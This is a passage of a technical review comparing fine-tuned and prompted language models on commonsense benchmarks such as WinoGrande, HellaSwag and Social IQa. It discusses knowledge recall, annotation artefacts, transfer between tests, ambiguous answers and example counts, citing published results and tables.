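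For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

Fine-tuning adds isolated facts slowly, but this may not apply fully to common sense. Learning that a tired person is more likely to want a rest could help with many WinoGrande questions, whereas knowing which county a town is in doesn't help with other towns. Fine-tuning might therefore still add useful everyday regularities.

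Ordinary fine-tuning isn't very good at improving access to stored facts, either. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training and told the models to answer without reasoning first. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

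| Model | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |

Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made stored answers easier to produce. Yang and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question from the models before reinforcement learning. For questions the models originally got wrong but answered correctly after training, the right answer was usually among these samples. The models already held many of these facts but gave the right answers too low a probability to produce them reliably.

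Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better on another test, PopQA, adding five or six points. All of these gains are small compared with the 24 points that Qwen3-8B gained on WinoGrande. If tuning worked on WinoGrande mainly by making stored facts easier to recall, we might expect larger gains on these tests. The comparison is rough because these models had to write out an answer, while a WinoGrande question offers two options. But it suggests that tuning on a commonsense test does something besides improve recall.

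The largest models still have trouble with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model might name the club where Oasis first played, but be unable to say which band played its first show at that club.

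GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common. Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly.

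The models recognized facts more easily than they recalled them. When they could choose from a list of options, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. This should help on multiple-choice tests, but only when the fact the model has to remember is one of the options. The options in the surgeon question are just two names, so the model still has to supply the rule about hospitals.

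### Stating a fact and using it

Bian and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT could use the common sense it had. They took 20 questions from each of 11 tests and asked ChatGPT what knowledge each question required. It had previously answered about half of these questions wrongly. Human annotators judged the knowledge it listed.

One PIQA question was about making an outdoor pillow from a trash bag or a tin can. ChatGPT's list of the knowledge needed to answer it included what an outdoor pillow is, familiarity with the materials, and how to tie a rubber band. It left out the deciding fact that a tin can is hard and a trash bag is soft. On average, the lists covered 84% of the knowledge the annotators considered necessary, but only 56% of what ChatGPT listed was relevant.

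Bian and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to explain the items on its lists, and 82.7% of its explanations were correct. Across the 11 tests, the accuracy of these explanations correlated only weakly with the accuracy of its answers (0.40, which could easily be chance with so few tests). How well it identified the relevant knowledge correlated much more strongly with answer accuracy (0.77). The contrast was clearest on MC-TACO, a test about time, where ChatGPT explained 86% of the relevant items correctly but answered only 52% of the questions correctly.

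ChatGPT therefore seems to fail more often because it doesn't pick out the relevant fact than because it lacks it. Social IQa is the main exception, but ChatGPT's 62% score there understates its knowledge, because it declined to answer 13 of the 100 questions and Bian and colleagues counted those as wrong.

The researchers also put ChatGPT's explanations in the prompt and asked the questions again. Of the 99 questions it had first answered wrongly, 28 became right, and of the 121 it had answered correctly, 24 became wrong. The sample contained far more errors than usual, which made the method look better than it would on the full sets of questions. ChatGPT averaged about 75% on those, and at that accuracy the same rates of change would lower its score by about eight points. Some answers would probably have changed anyway on a second attempt, and the study had no control for that.

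Explanations written by people helped more. Bian and colleagues tried two collections of them on ten CommonsenseQA questions that ChatGPT had answered wrongly. ChatGPT corrected four of its answers with one collection and eight with the other. Bian and colleagues took the remaining errors as evidence that ChatGPT can't apply knowledge reliably. One question asks what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its shape. Even after reading that air can't stay in an object with a hole, ChatGPT chose "punctured" instead of "full of air". It clearly failed to apply the fact, though the "not" in the question probably contributed. But eight corrections out of ten suggest that the right explanation was often all ChatGPT needed, unless the explanations gave away the answers.

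### Adding knowledge to the prompt

If missing facts cause the gap, supplying them in the prompt should close it. Li and colleagues tried this on Social IQa with five models of up to 7.1 billion parameters. They took facts from ATOMIC, ConceptNet, and COMET, a model trained to write everyday facts. For each answer option, they added the fact that gave that option the highest score.

Facts from COMET made almost no difference, changing accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, while facts from ConceptNet lowered it by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Earlier researchers had reported that COMET's facts raised GPT-2's accuracy from 41.1% to 47.5%, but Li and colleagues got GPT-2 to 46.7% without any facts by choosing a better prompt format and scoring method. Most of the apparent benefit of added knowledge therefore came from a weak baseline. Their method also had a weakness, because it gave each wrong option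 its best supporting fact too.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had more success with facts written for each question. They showed GPT-3 five questions, each with a helpful statement written by a person, and had it write up to 20 statements for every new question. A second model then answered the question once without a statement and once with each of them. If $k_m$ is the $m$-th statement and $k_0$ is blank, the final answer is

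$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{0 \le m \le M} P(a \mid k_m, q),$$

the option that received the highest probability in any of these attempts.

On CommonsenseQA, adding the statements from GPT-3 to the input raised the accuracy of an untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters from 39.9% to 47.3%. A fine-tuned T5 of the same size improved only from 85.2% to 85.3%, perhaps because it was already using most of the knowledge that GPT-3 could supply. With the statements, the untuned model still trailed by 38 points, compared with 45 without them.

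The untuned T5 may not have used the statements as knowledge. When Liu and colleagues gave it GPT-3's guesses at the answer instead, its accuracy rose further, to 51.8%. GPT-3 scored 71.6% when it answered the questions itself with examples in its prompt. The untuned T5 had learned in pretraining to fill in missing text, so its main problem was probably that it couldn't handle this kind of question.

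Supplying exactly the right facts made a much larger difference on QASC, a school science test whose questions each combine two known facts. With those two facts in the prompt, the untuned T5 rose from 48.2% to 76.9% and the tuned one from 81.8% to 90.1%, so the gap fell from 34 points to 13. This works only if someone already knows which facts a question depends on. Usually nobody has written down those facts for everyday questions, and ChatGPT did badly at choosing them in Bian and colleagues' study.

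## What a training set teaches besides common sense

A model fine-tuned on WinoGrande's 40,000 training sentences can learn the habits of the people who wrote them, though the sentences are too few to teach it much about the world. It can use those habits on the test, because the same writers wrote the test questions under the same instructions, and the questions went through the same filters. A model given a few examples in a prompt can learn much less about those habits. Any part of the gap that comes from knowing them reflects fit to one test and should disappear on a different test of the same skill.

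### Artefacts and the filters against them

An annotation artefact is a pattern that marks the right answer for reasons unrelated to the skill under test. HellaSwag shows how artefacts arise, because people wrote its right endings and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. In one item from Zellers and colleagues, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the right ending, he holds up a razor and starts to shave. In one wrong ending, he eats on a ladder while talking, and in another, he shows himself by way of a washer and dryer. The scene doesn't mention shaving, but only the shaving ending describes something people ordinarily do.

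Zellers and colleagues tried to remove such cues by adversarial filtering. They used a language model to write many wrong endings for each scene, then trained a classifier on part of the data to tell these from the real endings. They ran the classifier on the rest of the data and replaced the wrong endings it easily identified with new ones. They repeated this until the classifier did poorly, then had people check the resulting questions.

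The filter catches only the cues that its own classifier can find. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to inspect all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. It found grammar or spelling errors in the right ending of 24.1% of questions and in at least one wrong ending of 68.6%. In 85.1% of questions, it found utterly implausible wording in at least one wrong ending, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". On a sample, Gemini mostly agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

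Prompted models can use these cues too, which may be part of why Gopher often picked the right ending without being given the scene. The cues widen the gap only if fine-tuning makes a model better at using them. This can happen. Chizhov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on answer options alone, and the models learned to pick right answers without any question. WinoGrande's options are usually just two names, so they offer fewer such cues. Any pattern a fine-tuned model exploits there has to be in how people wrote the whole sentences.

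### Moving a tuned model to another test

If tuning on one commonsense test improves common sense in general, the improvement should carry over to other such tests. In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) tuned a RoBERTa system on each of five tests and tried it on the other four. The tests were HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, aNLI (which asks which of two explanations fits between two events) and CycIC (general questions, such as which of five objects is usually the biggest).

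| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | **81.9** | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.1 | **83.5** | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | **75.6** | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQa | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | **76.9** | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | **81.1** |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 33.3 | 20 |

Every move to another test lowered accuracy. Kejriwal and Shen express the loss as a share of the score on the home test,

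$$\text{loss} = \frac{A_{\text{home}} - A_{\text{away}}}{A_{\text{home}}},$$

where $A_{\text{home}}$ is the accuracy of a model tuned on the test in question and $A_{\text{away}}$ that of a model tuned on another one. The losses ranged from 7.1% (from aNLI to PIQA) to 56.7% (from HellaSwag to CycIC). The low figure flatters the model, since guessing alone gives 50% on PIQA. Measured against the 25.6 points by which the PIQA-tuned model beat guessing, the aNLI-tuned model lost 21%.

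RoBERTa's lead over much larger prompted models depended on fine-tuning it for the same test it was scored on. Fine-tuned on HellaSwag, it scored 83.5% on that test, ahead of GPT-3's 79.3% with examples in the prompt. When it was fine-tuned on any of the other tests instead, it scored between 49.0% and 61.1% on HellaSwag. On Social IQa, RoBERTa scored 49.3% to 53.1% when fine-tuned on other tests, close to the 50.2% that Gopher reached with no examples in the prompt.

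Fit to the test is only one possible reason that models lose accuracy on other tests. The tests also differ in format and draw on different knowledge, and learning how people react to spilled food doesn't help much with removing soap scum. Kejriwal and Shen argue that the number of options can't explain the pattern, since Social IQa, with three options, had larger relative losses than HellaSwag, with four, in most cases. They suspect dataset bias, partly because whenever all four models trained on other tests got an aNLI or PIQA question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. This is weak evidence, since those questions have only two options and therefore only one wrong answer.

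HellaSwag and its predecessor SWAG have the same format, in which a model picks the next event in a scene from four endings. Zellers and colleagues found that a model tuned on SWAG still scored 12 points lower on HellaSwag than one tuned on HellaSwag itself. In the other direction, the HellaSwag-tuned model scored 15 points lower on SWAG than the SWAG-tuned one, so differences in format can't explain either gap. On HellaSwag's WikiHow scenes, a kind of text that SWAG doesn't contain, the SWAG-tuned model scored 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

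### What the model takes from its training answers

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, kept the test fixed and changed the training set instead. Their main test, ProtoQA, asks open questions about typical situations and scores the answers against those of 100 people. They adapted GPT-2 and BART in three ways. Fine-tuning changed all the weights, prefix-tuning learned extra vectors for each layer, and Autoprompt searched for a few tokens to add to the input. On the models' first answers, fine-tuning scored 49.3 with GPT-2 and 53.6 with BART, prefix-tuning 42.7 and 45.5, and Autoprompt 25.5 and 28.2.

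The researchers then removed every training question whose answers shared words with the test answers. Fine-tuning did much worse and prefix-tuning dropped somewhat less, while Autoprompt scored about as well as before, which made it the best of the three. When they kept only the training questions most similar to the test questions, less than 40% of the data, fine-tuning did as well as with the full set. Ma and colleagues conclude that Autoprompt learns only the form of the task, while fine-tuning also learns the content of its training answers.

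One example shows how the content of a training set can help a model for the wrong reason. The model learned the answer "cauliflower" from a training question about vegetables that people like to steam. It gave the same answer when the test asked for a vegetable as large as your head, and it was right.

The experiment puts fine-tuning at a hidden disadvantage, because a model that never sees the common answers in thousands of training questions may learn to avoid them. A second test, CommonGen, allows a cleaner comparison. Models must write a sentence that uses three to five given concepts. Ma and colleagues trained on two sets of equal size, one random and one with little overlap with the test. Using the low-overlap set instead of the random one lowered fine-tuning's score by 2.6 BLEU points and prefix-tuning's by only 0.6. Fine-tuning therefore depended more on overlap, but the effect was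 small on this task.

Researchers rewrote 30 ProtoQA questions so that the reasoning stayed the same but the answers changed. Human judges accepted 54.8% of the fine-tuned BART's answers to the original questions and 42.3% of its answers to the new ones. The new questions were probably just harder, since Autoprompt's acceptance rate fell by about as much, from 43.7% to 30.9%. BART's drop is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

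### A perfect score from sentence patterns

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, November 2026) gives a much clearer case of a model learning the form of a test. It used 5,760 questions that a program built from six templates. In a typical question, you are walking south along the east shore of a lake and must say which direction the lake is in. The answer is west. If you are on the east shore of an island instead, the sea is to the east. Answering takes a little everyday knowledge, namely that a lake lies inside its shore and the sea lies outside an island's.

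Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 4.4% without examples, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. It mostly repeated a direction from the question. It scored 11.4% with 16 solved examples, 20.0% with 400, and 100% after fine-tuning. In an earlier study, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 92% without examples.

In all six templates, the correct answer is the second direction in the question if the question is about the sea, and the opposite of that direction otherwise. A model can score 100% by following this rule without working out where anything is. Andreakis and colleagues left out parts of the training data to see what Gemma had learned.

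| Training data | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 78% of all questions | all templates | 100% |
| Everything except two verbs, such as "unicycling" | questions with those verbs | 100% |
| Everything except the road template | road template | 100% |
| The simplest lake template only | the two island templates | 0% |
| Everything except north-east and south-west | questions with those directions | 33.3% |

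The model handled new verbs and one new template, so it hadn't just memorized sentences. But after training on lakes alone, it also reversed the direction for islands and got every answer backwards. The training didn't help with StepGame, another test of spatial reasoning, either. The models tuned in these experiments scored 12.7% to 14.9% there, compared with 14.2% before tuning. Their PIQA scores fell from 72.0% to between 65.3% and 70.3%.

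The researchers also got 100% on the full test from a model trained only on questions they wrote themselves, which used other verbs and settings, such as someone promenading along the border of a blue square. This doesn't establish real generalization, because they had designed those questions by studying the test's templates and adding new sentence patterns wherever the model failed. The 8-point lead over o1 is therefore the lead of a model built around this test over one that had no special preparation for it. Human-written tests such as WinoGrande have no rule this simple, so a tuned model can't fit them as completely.

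### Whether prompting carries over better

Earlier researchers had reported that fine-tuned models generalize worse than prompted ones, often after comparing small tuned models with much larger prompted ones. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison with Meta's OPT models at seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave both methods 16 examples.

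The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with examples from the datasets RTE and MNLI. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, which requires the same skill but is built differently from the training data. It detects models that rely on shared words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", though every word of it appears there. The table shows how many points fine-tuning was ahead on HANS when both methods used a model of the same size.

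| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning matched or beat prompting at nearly every model size. The older conclusion returns if the prompted 30-billion-parameter model is compared with the tuned 125-million-parameter one, where prompting leads by 11 points with RTE and 7 with MNLI. Results varied a lot between runs and depended on when training was stopped. On the study's other task, recognizing paraphrases, most models did no better than always giving the most common answer.

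Prompting did better than fine-tuning in an experiment on learning new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) invented facts that couldn't have been in Gemini 1.5 Flash's pretraining data. They either fine-tuned the model on these facts or put all or a large part of them in the prompt. In one dataset, the model learns that a made-up person directed a certain film and must then pick the director from four names. With the facts in its prompt, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on sentences that always put the name first, it was almost never right, far worse than guessing. It always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences.

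Prompting also did better than fine-tuning, by smaller margins, on reversed comparisons between made-up creatures and on chains of inference within an invented system of 110 categories. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and in many cases beat it, after Lampinen and colleagues put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model write out what followed from it, and added those inferences to the training set. The original data already contained this information, but ordinary training had stored it in a form that could be used in only one direction.

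In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages whose sentences are meaningless strings of symbols that follow a grammar. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random string with one error. Guessing gives 0.5.

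With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Those figures involve different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods had the same strings. When Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and did well only on the language closest to the original. When the researchers repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning did better out of distribution too, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

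None of these three studies tested common sense. Lampinen and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues deliberately excluded anything a model might already know about the world, while a WinoGrande question depends on such knowledge. The task in Mosbach and colleagues' study is the closest match, because the model already has most of what it needs from pretraining. Their result suggests tuning doesn't have to produce a narrow skill. But 16 examples give a model little chance to learn patterns specific to a dataset, and the fine-tuned models that beat prompting on commonsense tests were usually trained on thousands. Mosbach and colleagues did try up to 128 examples, and their larger models generalized better with more data.

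### Disputed answers

Some of what a tuned model learns may be how annotators settle questions that have no clear answer. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer option, which they saw without the other options. In 22.4% of the questions from each test, the official answer was not the option with the highest average rating. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for it. "Proud" is not the official answer, although it averaged 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished".

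With only five ratings per option, some of these mismatches must be due to chance. When other people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the official answer in more than 87% of questions. Still, both people and models did worse on the mismatched questions, and the models' accuracy fell further. On those from Social IQa, people agreed with the official answer 71.2% of the time, while GPT-4, given ten solved examples, agreed 53.8% of the time. On the remaining questions, the figures were 94.4% and 89.9%.

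A simple model shows how such questions can reward tuning. Suppose a share $d$ of the questions have two equally good options, and that annotators' choices follow some habit, such as preferring the milder reaction, with probability $h$. A prompted model with perfect common sense but no knowledge of the habit gets half of these questions right. A tuned model that has learned the habit gets a share $h$ of them right. This adds

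$$d\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

to the gap, although the tuned model knows nothing more about people. If $d$ is 20% and $h$ is 80% (invented figures), that comes to 6 points. If annotators choose at random, $h$ is one half and the term is zero, because there is no habit to learn. Random errors lower both scores, and only consistent ones favour tuning.

Palta and colleagues tested no tuned models, so the size of this effect is unknown. If tuning raised GPT-4 to the human level on the mismatched Social IQa questions and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by about four points, far less than the 25.7 points between Gopher and UNICORN. Much of that older gap has since closed. On Palta and colleagues' sample, which has a margin of error of about six points, GPT-4 scored 81.7% and the open model Yi 34B scored 87.0%. UNICORN had scored 83.2% on the full test.

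HellaSwag has a similar problem. Gemini labeled 8.0% of its questions as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having an official answer that isn't the best. A perfect reasoner who knew nothing about the dataset would miss about half of the first group and all of the second, and score about 95%. The tuned Qwen3-8B scored 95.6% and CompassMTL 96.1%. These models may have learned which of two good endings the dataset tends to mark as right. But a majority vote of people also reaches 95.6%, so many of the endings that Gemini labeled as equally good probably aren't.

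### Paraphrases and other tasks

Rewording the questions is another way to check how much a score depends on their form. *WinoWhat* moves the blank in each WinoGrande sentence to the end and leaves out 82 faulty questions. The surgeon sentence, for instance, might become "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so the easier cases always went to ___". All ten models in the main comparison scored lower on the paraphrases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the largest OPT model both fell from 69% to 58%.

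These models had no training on WinoGrande, so prompted scores also depend on how the test words its questions. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorized the original questions and found that memorization made little difference. Some of the drop on the paraphrases may come from the scoring, because the researchers compared the probability of the text after the blank for the originals and the probability of the names themselves for the paraphrases. The study includes no fine-tuned models, which would be the most important comparison here. If a fine-tuned model lost 20 points on the paraphrases and a prompted one lost 10, about half of a 20-point gap between them on the originals would come from WinoGrande's wording.

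Cleaner questions may not make the scores more informative. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans examined whether a model's rank on commonsense tests predicts its rank on other tasks that need common sense. They ran 23 models from six families on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa and on a reworked version of each. The reworked versions included *WinoWhat* and GoldenSwag, which keeps only about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 validation questions. They also tested the models on eight other tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what someone wrongly believes.

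To test whether the scores help with unfamiliar models, they fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the sixth. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Task | $R^2$ from size and general tests | $R^2$ with commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs (what a character thinks is true) | −0.28 | 0.48 |
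| TRIP (whether a story is physically possible) | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Commonsense scores predicted those two tasks best. They somewhat predicted results on presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, but did not usefully predict results on sarcasm or a test of speakers' emotions. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a commonsense test and one of the other tasks. The reworked tests mostly ranked the models as the originals did and predicted the other tasks no better. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, while *WinoWhat*'s was only 0.35.

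Some of the weak results may reflect small samples, since the emotion test has 31 questions and the test on time in conversations has 60. Even the strong correlations could come from general ability. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, none of the individual correlations remained statistically significant.

The study compares different models, not the same model before and after tuning. A better model usually scores higher on many tests at once, so even a flawed test can partly predict results on others. Tuning on WinoGrande can raise the WinoGrande score without changing anything else, so a tuned model's score is probably a worse guide to its other abilities than the same score from a prompted model.

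## How much of the gap is the number of examples

A prompt usually holds a few dozen solved examples, while WinoGrande's training set has about 40,000. On the recipe test STEPS, prompted models got 4 examples and fine-tuned models got 2.68 million. Fine-tuned models may therefore lead mainly because they get more data. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on as few examples as a prompt holds, and by writing prompts with thousands of examples.

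### Tuning on a few dozen examples

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, tuned a model on 20 to 70 examples per test, as many as Brown and colleagues put in GPT-3's prompts. OpenAI never released those examples, so Liu's team drew five random sets for each test and reported the median result.

Their method, T-Few, starts from T0, a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 that had already learned many tasks written as instructions. T-Few leaves T0's weights fixed and learns a few vectors that strengthen or weaken its internal activations. In an attention layer with queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, the output becomes

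$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K^{\top})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element, $d_k$ is the length of each key, and $l_k$ and $l_v$ are learned vectors. A third vector does the same in the layers that process each token separately. All the added numbers for one task take up 4.2 megabytes. Small as this change is, $l_k$ can alter how a question's tokens share their attention, which a prompt can't do within a single layer.

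T-Few also trains on the wrong options. One part of its training objective is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp S_{\text{avg}}(y)}{\sum_{k} \exp S_{\text{avg}}(y_k)},$$

where $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the per-token average from candidate scoring, $y$ is the right option and the sum runs over all the options. Making $L$ smaller raises the right option's score relative to the others. Another part lowers the probability of the words in wrong options. Without these two parts, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 52.1% on HellaSwag and from 74.3% to 71.9% on WinoGrande.

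The table compares T-Few with prompted models, including the version of T5 from which T0's developers started.

| Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | COPA | StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few (11 billion), tuned on 20–70 examples | 67.1 | 74.3 | 93.0 | 97.9 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), few-shot | 79.3 | 77.7 | 92.0 | 87.7 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion), few-shot | 71.3 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| T0 (11 billion), no examples | 33.7 | 60.5 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
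| T5 (11 billion), few-shot | 61.0 | 56.9 | 68.0 | 62.8 |

Over all 11 tests, T-Few averaged 72.4% and the largest GPT-3 averaged 66.6%. On the four commonsense tests, however, GPT-3 averaged about one point more. T-Few's overall lead came from the other seven, most of which measure whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Compared with the GPT-3 closest to its size, T-Few did better on three of the four commonsense tests but worse on HellaSwag. Most of its success on COPA and StoryCloze came from T0's earlier training, since T0 scored within about three points of it without any examples.

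Combined with UNICORN's scores, these results allow a rough estimate of how much the number of examples matters, because UNICORN is also an 11-billion-parameter T5. The prompted column below uses the better of T5 and T0. (T0 has no few-shot score because adding examples to its prompt made it worse.)

| Test | Prompted | Tuned on 20–70 examples | Tuned on the full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.0 | 67.1 | 93.9 |
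| WinoGrande | 60.5 | 74.3 | 91.3 |

On HellaSwag, tuning on a few dozen examples added 6 points, and tuning on the full training set added another 27. On WinoGrande, the gains were 14 points and a further 17. By this estimate, the extra examples account for about four fifths of the gap on HellaSwag and a little over half on WinoGrande.

The estimate is loose, because UNICORN's developers trained all its weights and also trained it on related tests. T5 may also be a poor model to prompt, which would exaggerate the benefit of tuning on a few examples. A model can also learn the habits of a test's writers from the extra examples, as well as common sense, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one.

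The results of tuning on so few examples also depend heavily on the method. When Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter T0 in the ordinary way, it scored 39.2% on HellaSwag and 54.5% on WinoGrande, not far above chance. With the full T-Few recipe, the same model reached 51.2% and 62.6%. The recipe runs for 1,000 steps of eight examples each, or about 200 passes through a typical set of 41 examples. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some earlier comparisons fine-tuned for only one to five passes, which may be too few when there is little data.

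T-Few is far cheaper to run than GPT-3 with a long prompt. A typical question and its options come to 103 tokens, and each of the 41 examples adds 98. Liu and colleagues estimate the computation per question, counted in arithmetic operations, as

$$\text{GPT-3: } 2 \times 175 \times 10^{9} \times (41 \times 98 + 103) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{15},$$

$$\text{T-Few: } 11 \times 10^{9} \times 103 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}.$$

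GPT-3 uses almost 1,300 times as much computation as T-Few to answer a question. The examples in the prompt account for a factor of 40, and the rest comes from GPT-3's size and design. Storing the processed examples and reusing them for later questions would remove most of that factor. Training T-Few takes about as much computation as answering 20 questions with GPT-3, and cost about two dollars in 2022.

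### Where tuning overtakes prompting

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the same models with the same examples. It tests Google's Gemma 2 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks, such as matching brackets, that were difficult for language models in 2022. Most tasks had about 150 examples. For prompting, the paper reports the best result from prompts with 1 to 100 examples.

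| Parameters | Prompted, 30 available | Tuned on 30 | Gap | Prompted, about 150 available | Tuned on about 150 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2 | 27.3 | −9.9 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 13.1 |
| 9 billion | 57.1 | 52.8 | −4.3 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 13.1 |
| 27 billion | 64.6 | 62.6 | −2.0 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 8.4 |

With 30 examples, prompting scored higher than fine-tuning at every model size, but with about 150, fine-tuning scored 8 to 13 points higher. The prompted scores hardly changed, so the reversal came from the tuned models' improvement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger prompted model, did gain from the extra examples, rising from 72.8% to 76.6%.

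The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes few-shot prompting depends on the task. On 11 other language tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, the two methods scored within a point of each other for the two larger Gemma models. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning matched or beat few-shot prompting with only 16 examples. For the main commonsense tests, nobody has published a comparison that uses one model and gives both methods the same, steadily increasing number of examples.

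### Prompts with thousands of examples

Newer models can process much longer prompts than GPT-3 could. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to about 2,000 examples, mostly on versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Five of its six datasets involve sorting short texts into categories, such as types of bank request or types of question, and the sixth involves summarizing conversations.

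Putting 1,000 examples in the prompt instead of 10 raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points across the five classification tasks. With relatively few examples, prompting usually beat LoRA on the same model. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with the best long prompt, even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually reached the highest accuracy, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, which has 151 categories, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

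These results show that a prompted model can make good use of a thousand examples, but the way it uses them is less encouraging for common sense. Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention so that each example could draw only on others near it, while the test question could still draw on all of them. On bank requests, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. The model therefore seems to mostly look up the examples that resemble the question, rather than combine them all into a general rule.

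Picking examples similar to each question helped less when the prompt held more examples. On the bank requests, it raised accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. A long prompt of random examples is likely to include a similar request anyway.

Looking up a close match works well for bank requests because many customers ask the same thing, such as why a payment failed. For a WinoGrande question, even thousands of examples may include no close match. Prompt length is no longer the obstacle, since WinoGrande's training questions average about 25 tokens and an 80,000-token prompt could hold roughly 3,200 of them.

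None of these long-prompt experiments used a commonsense test. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) notes that earlier work with many examples mostly used sorting tasks that need little reasoning. It adds mathematics problems and questions about detective stories.

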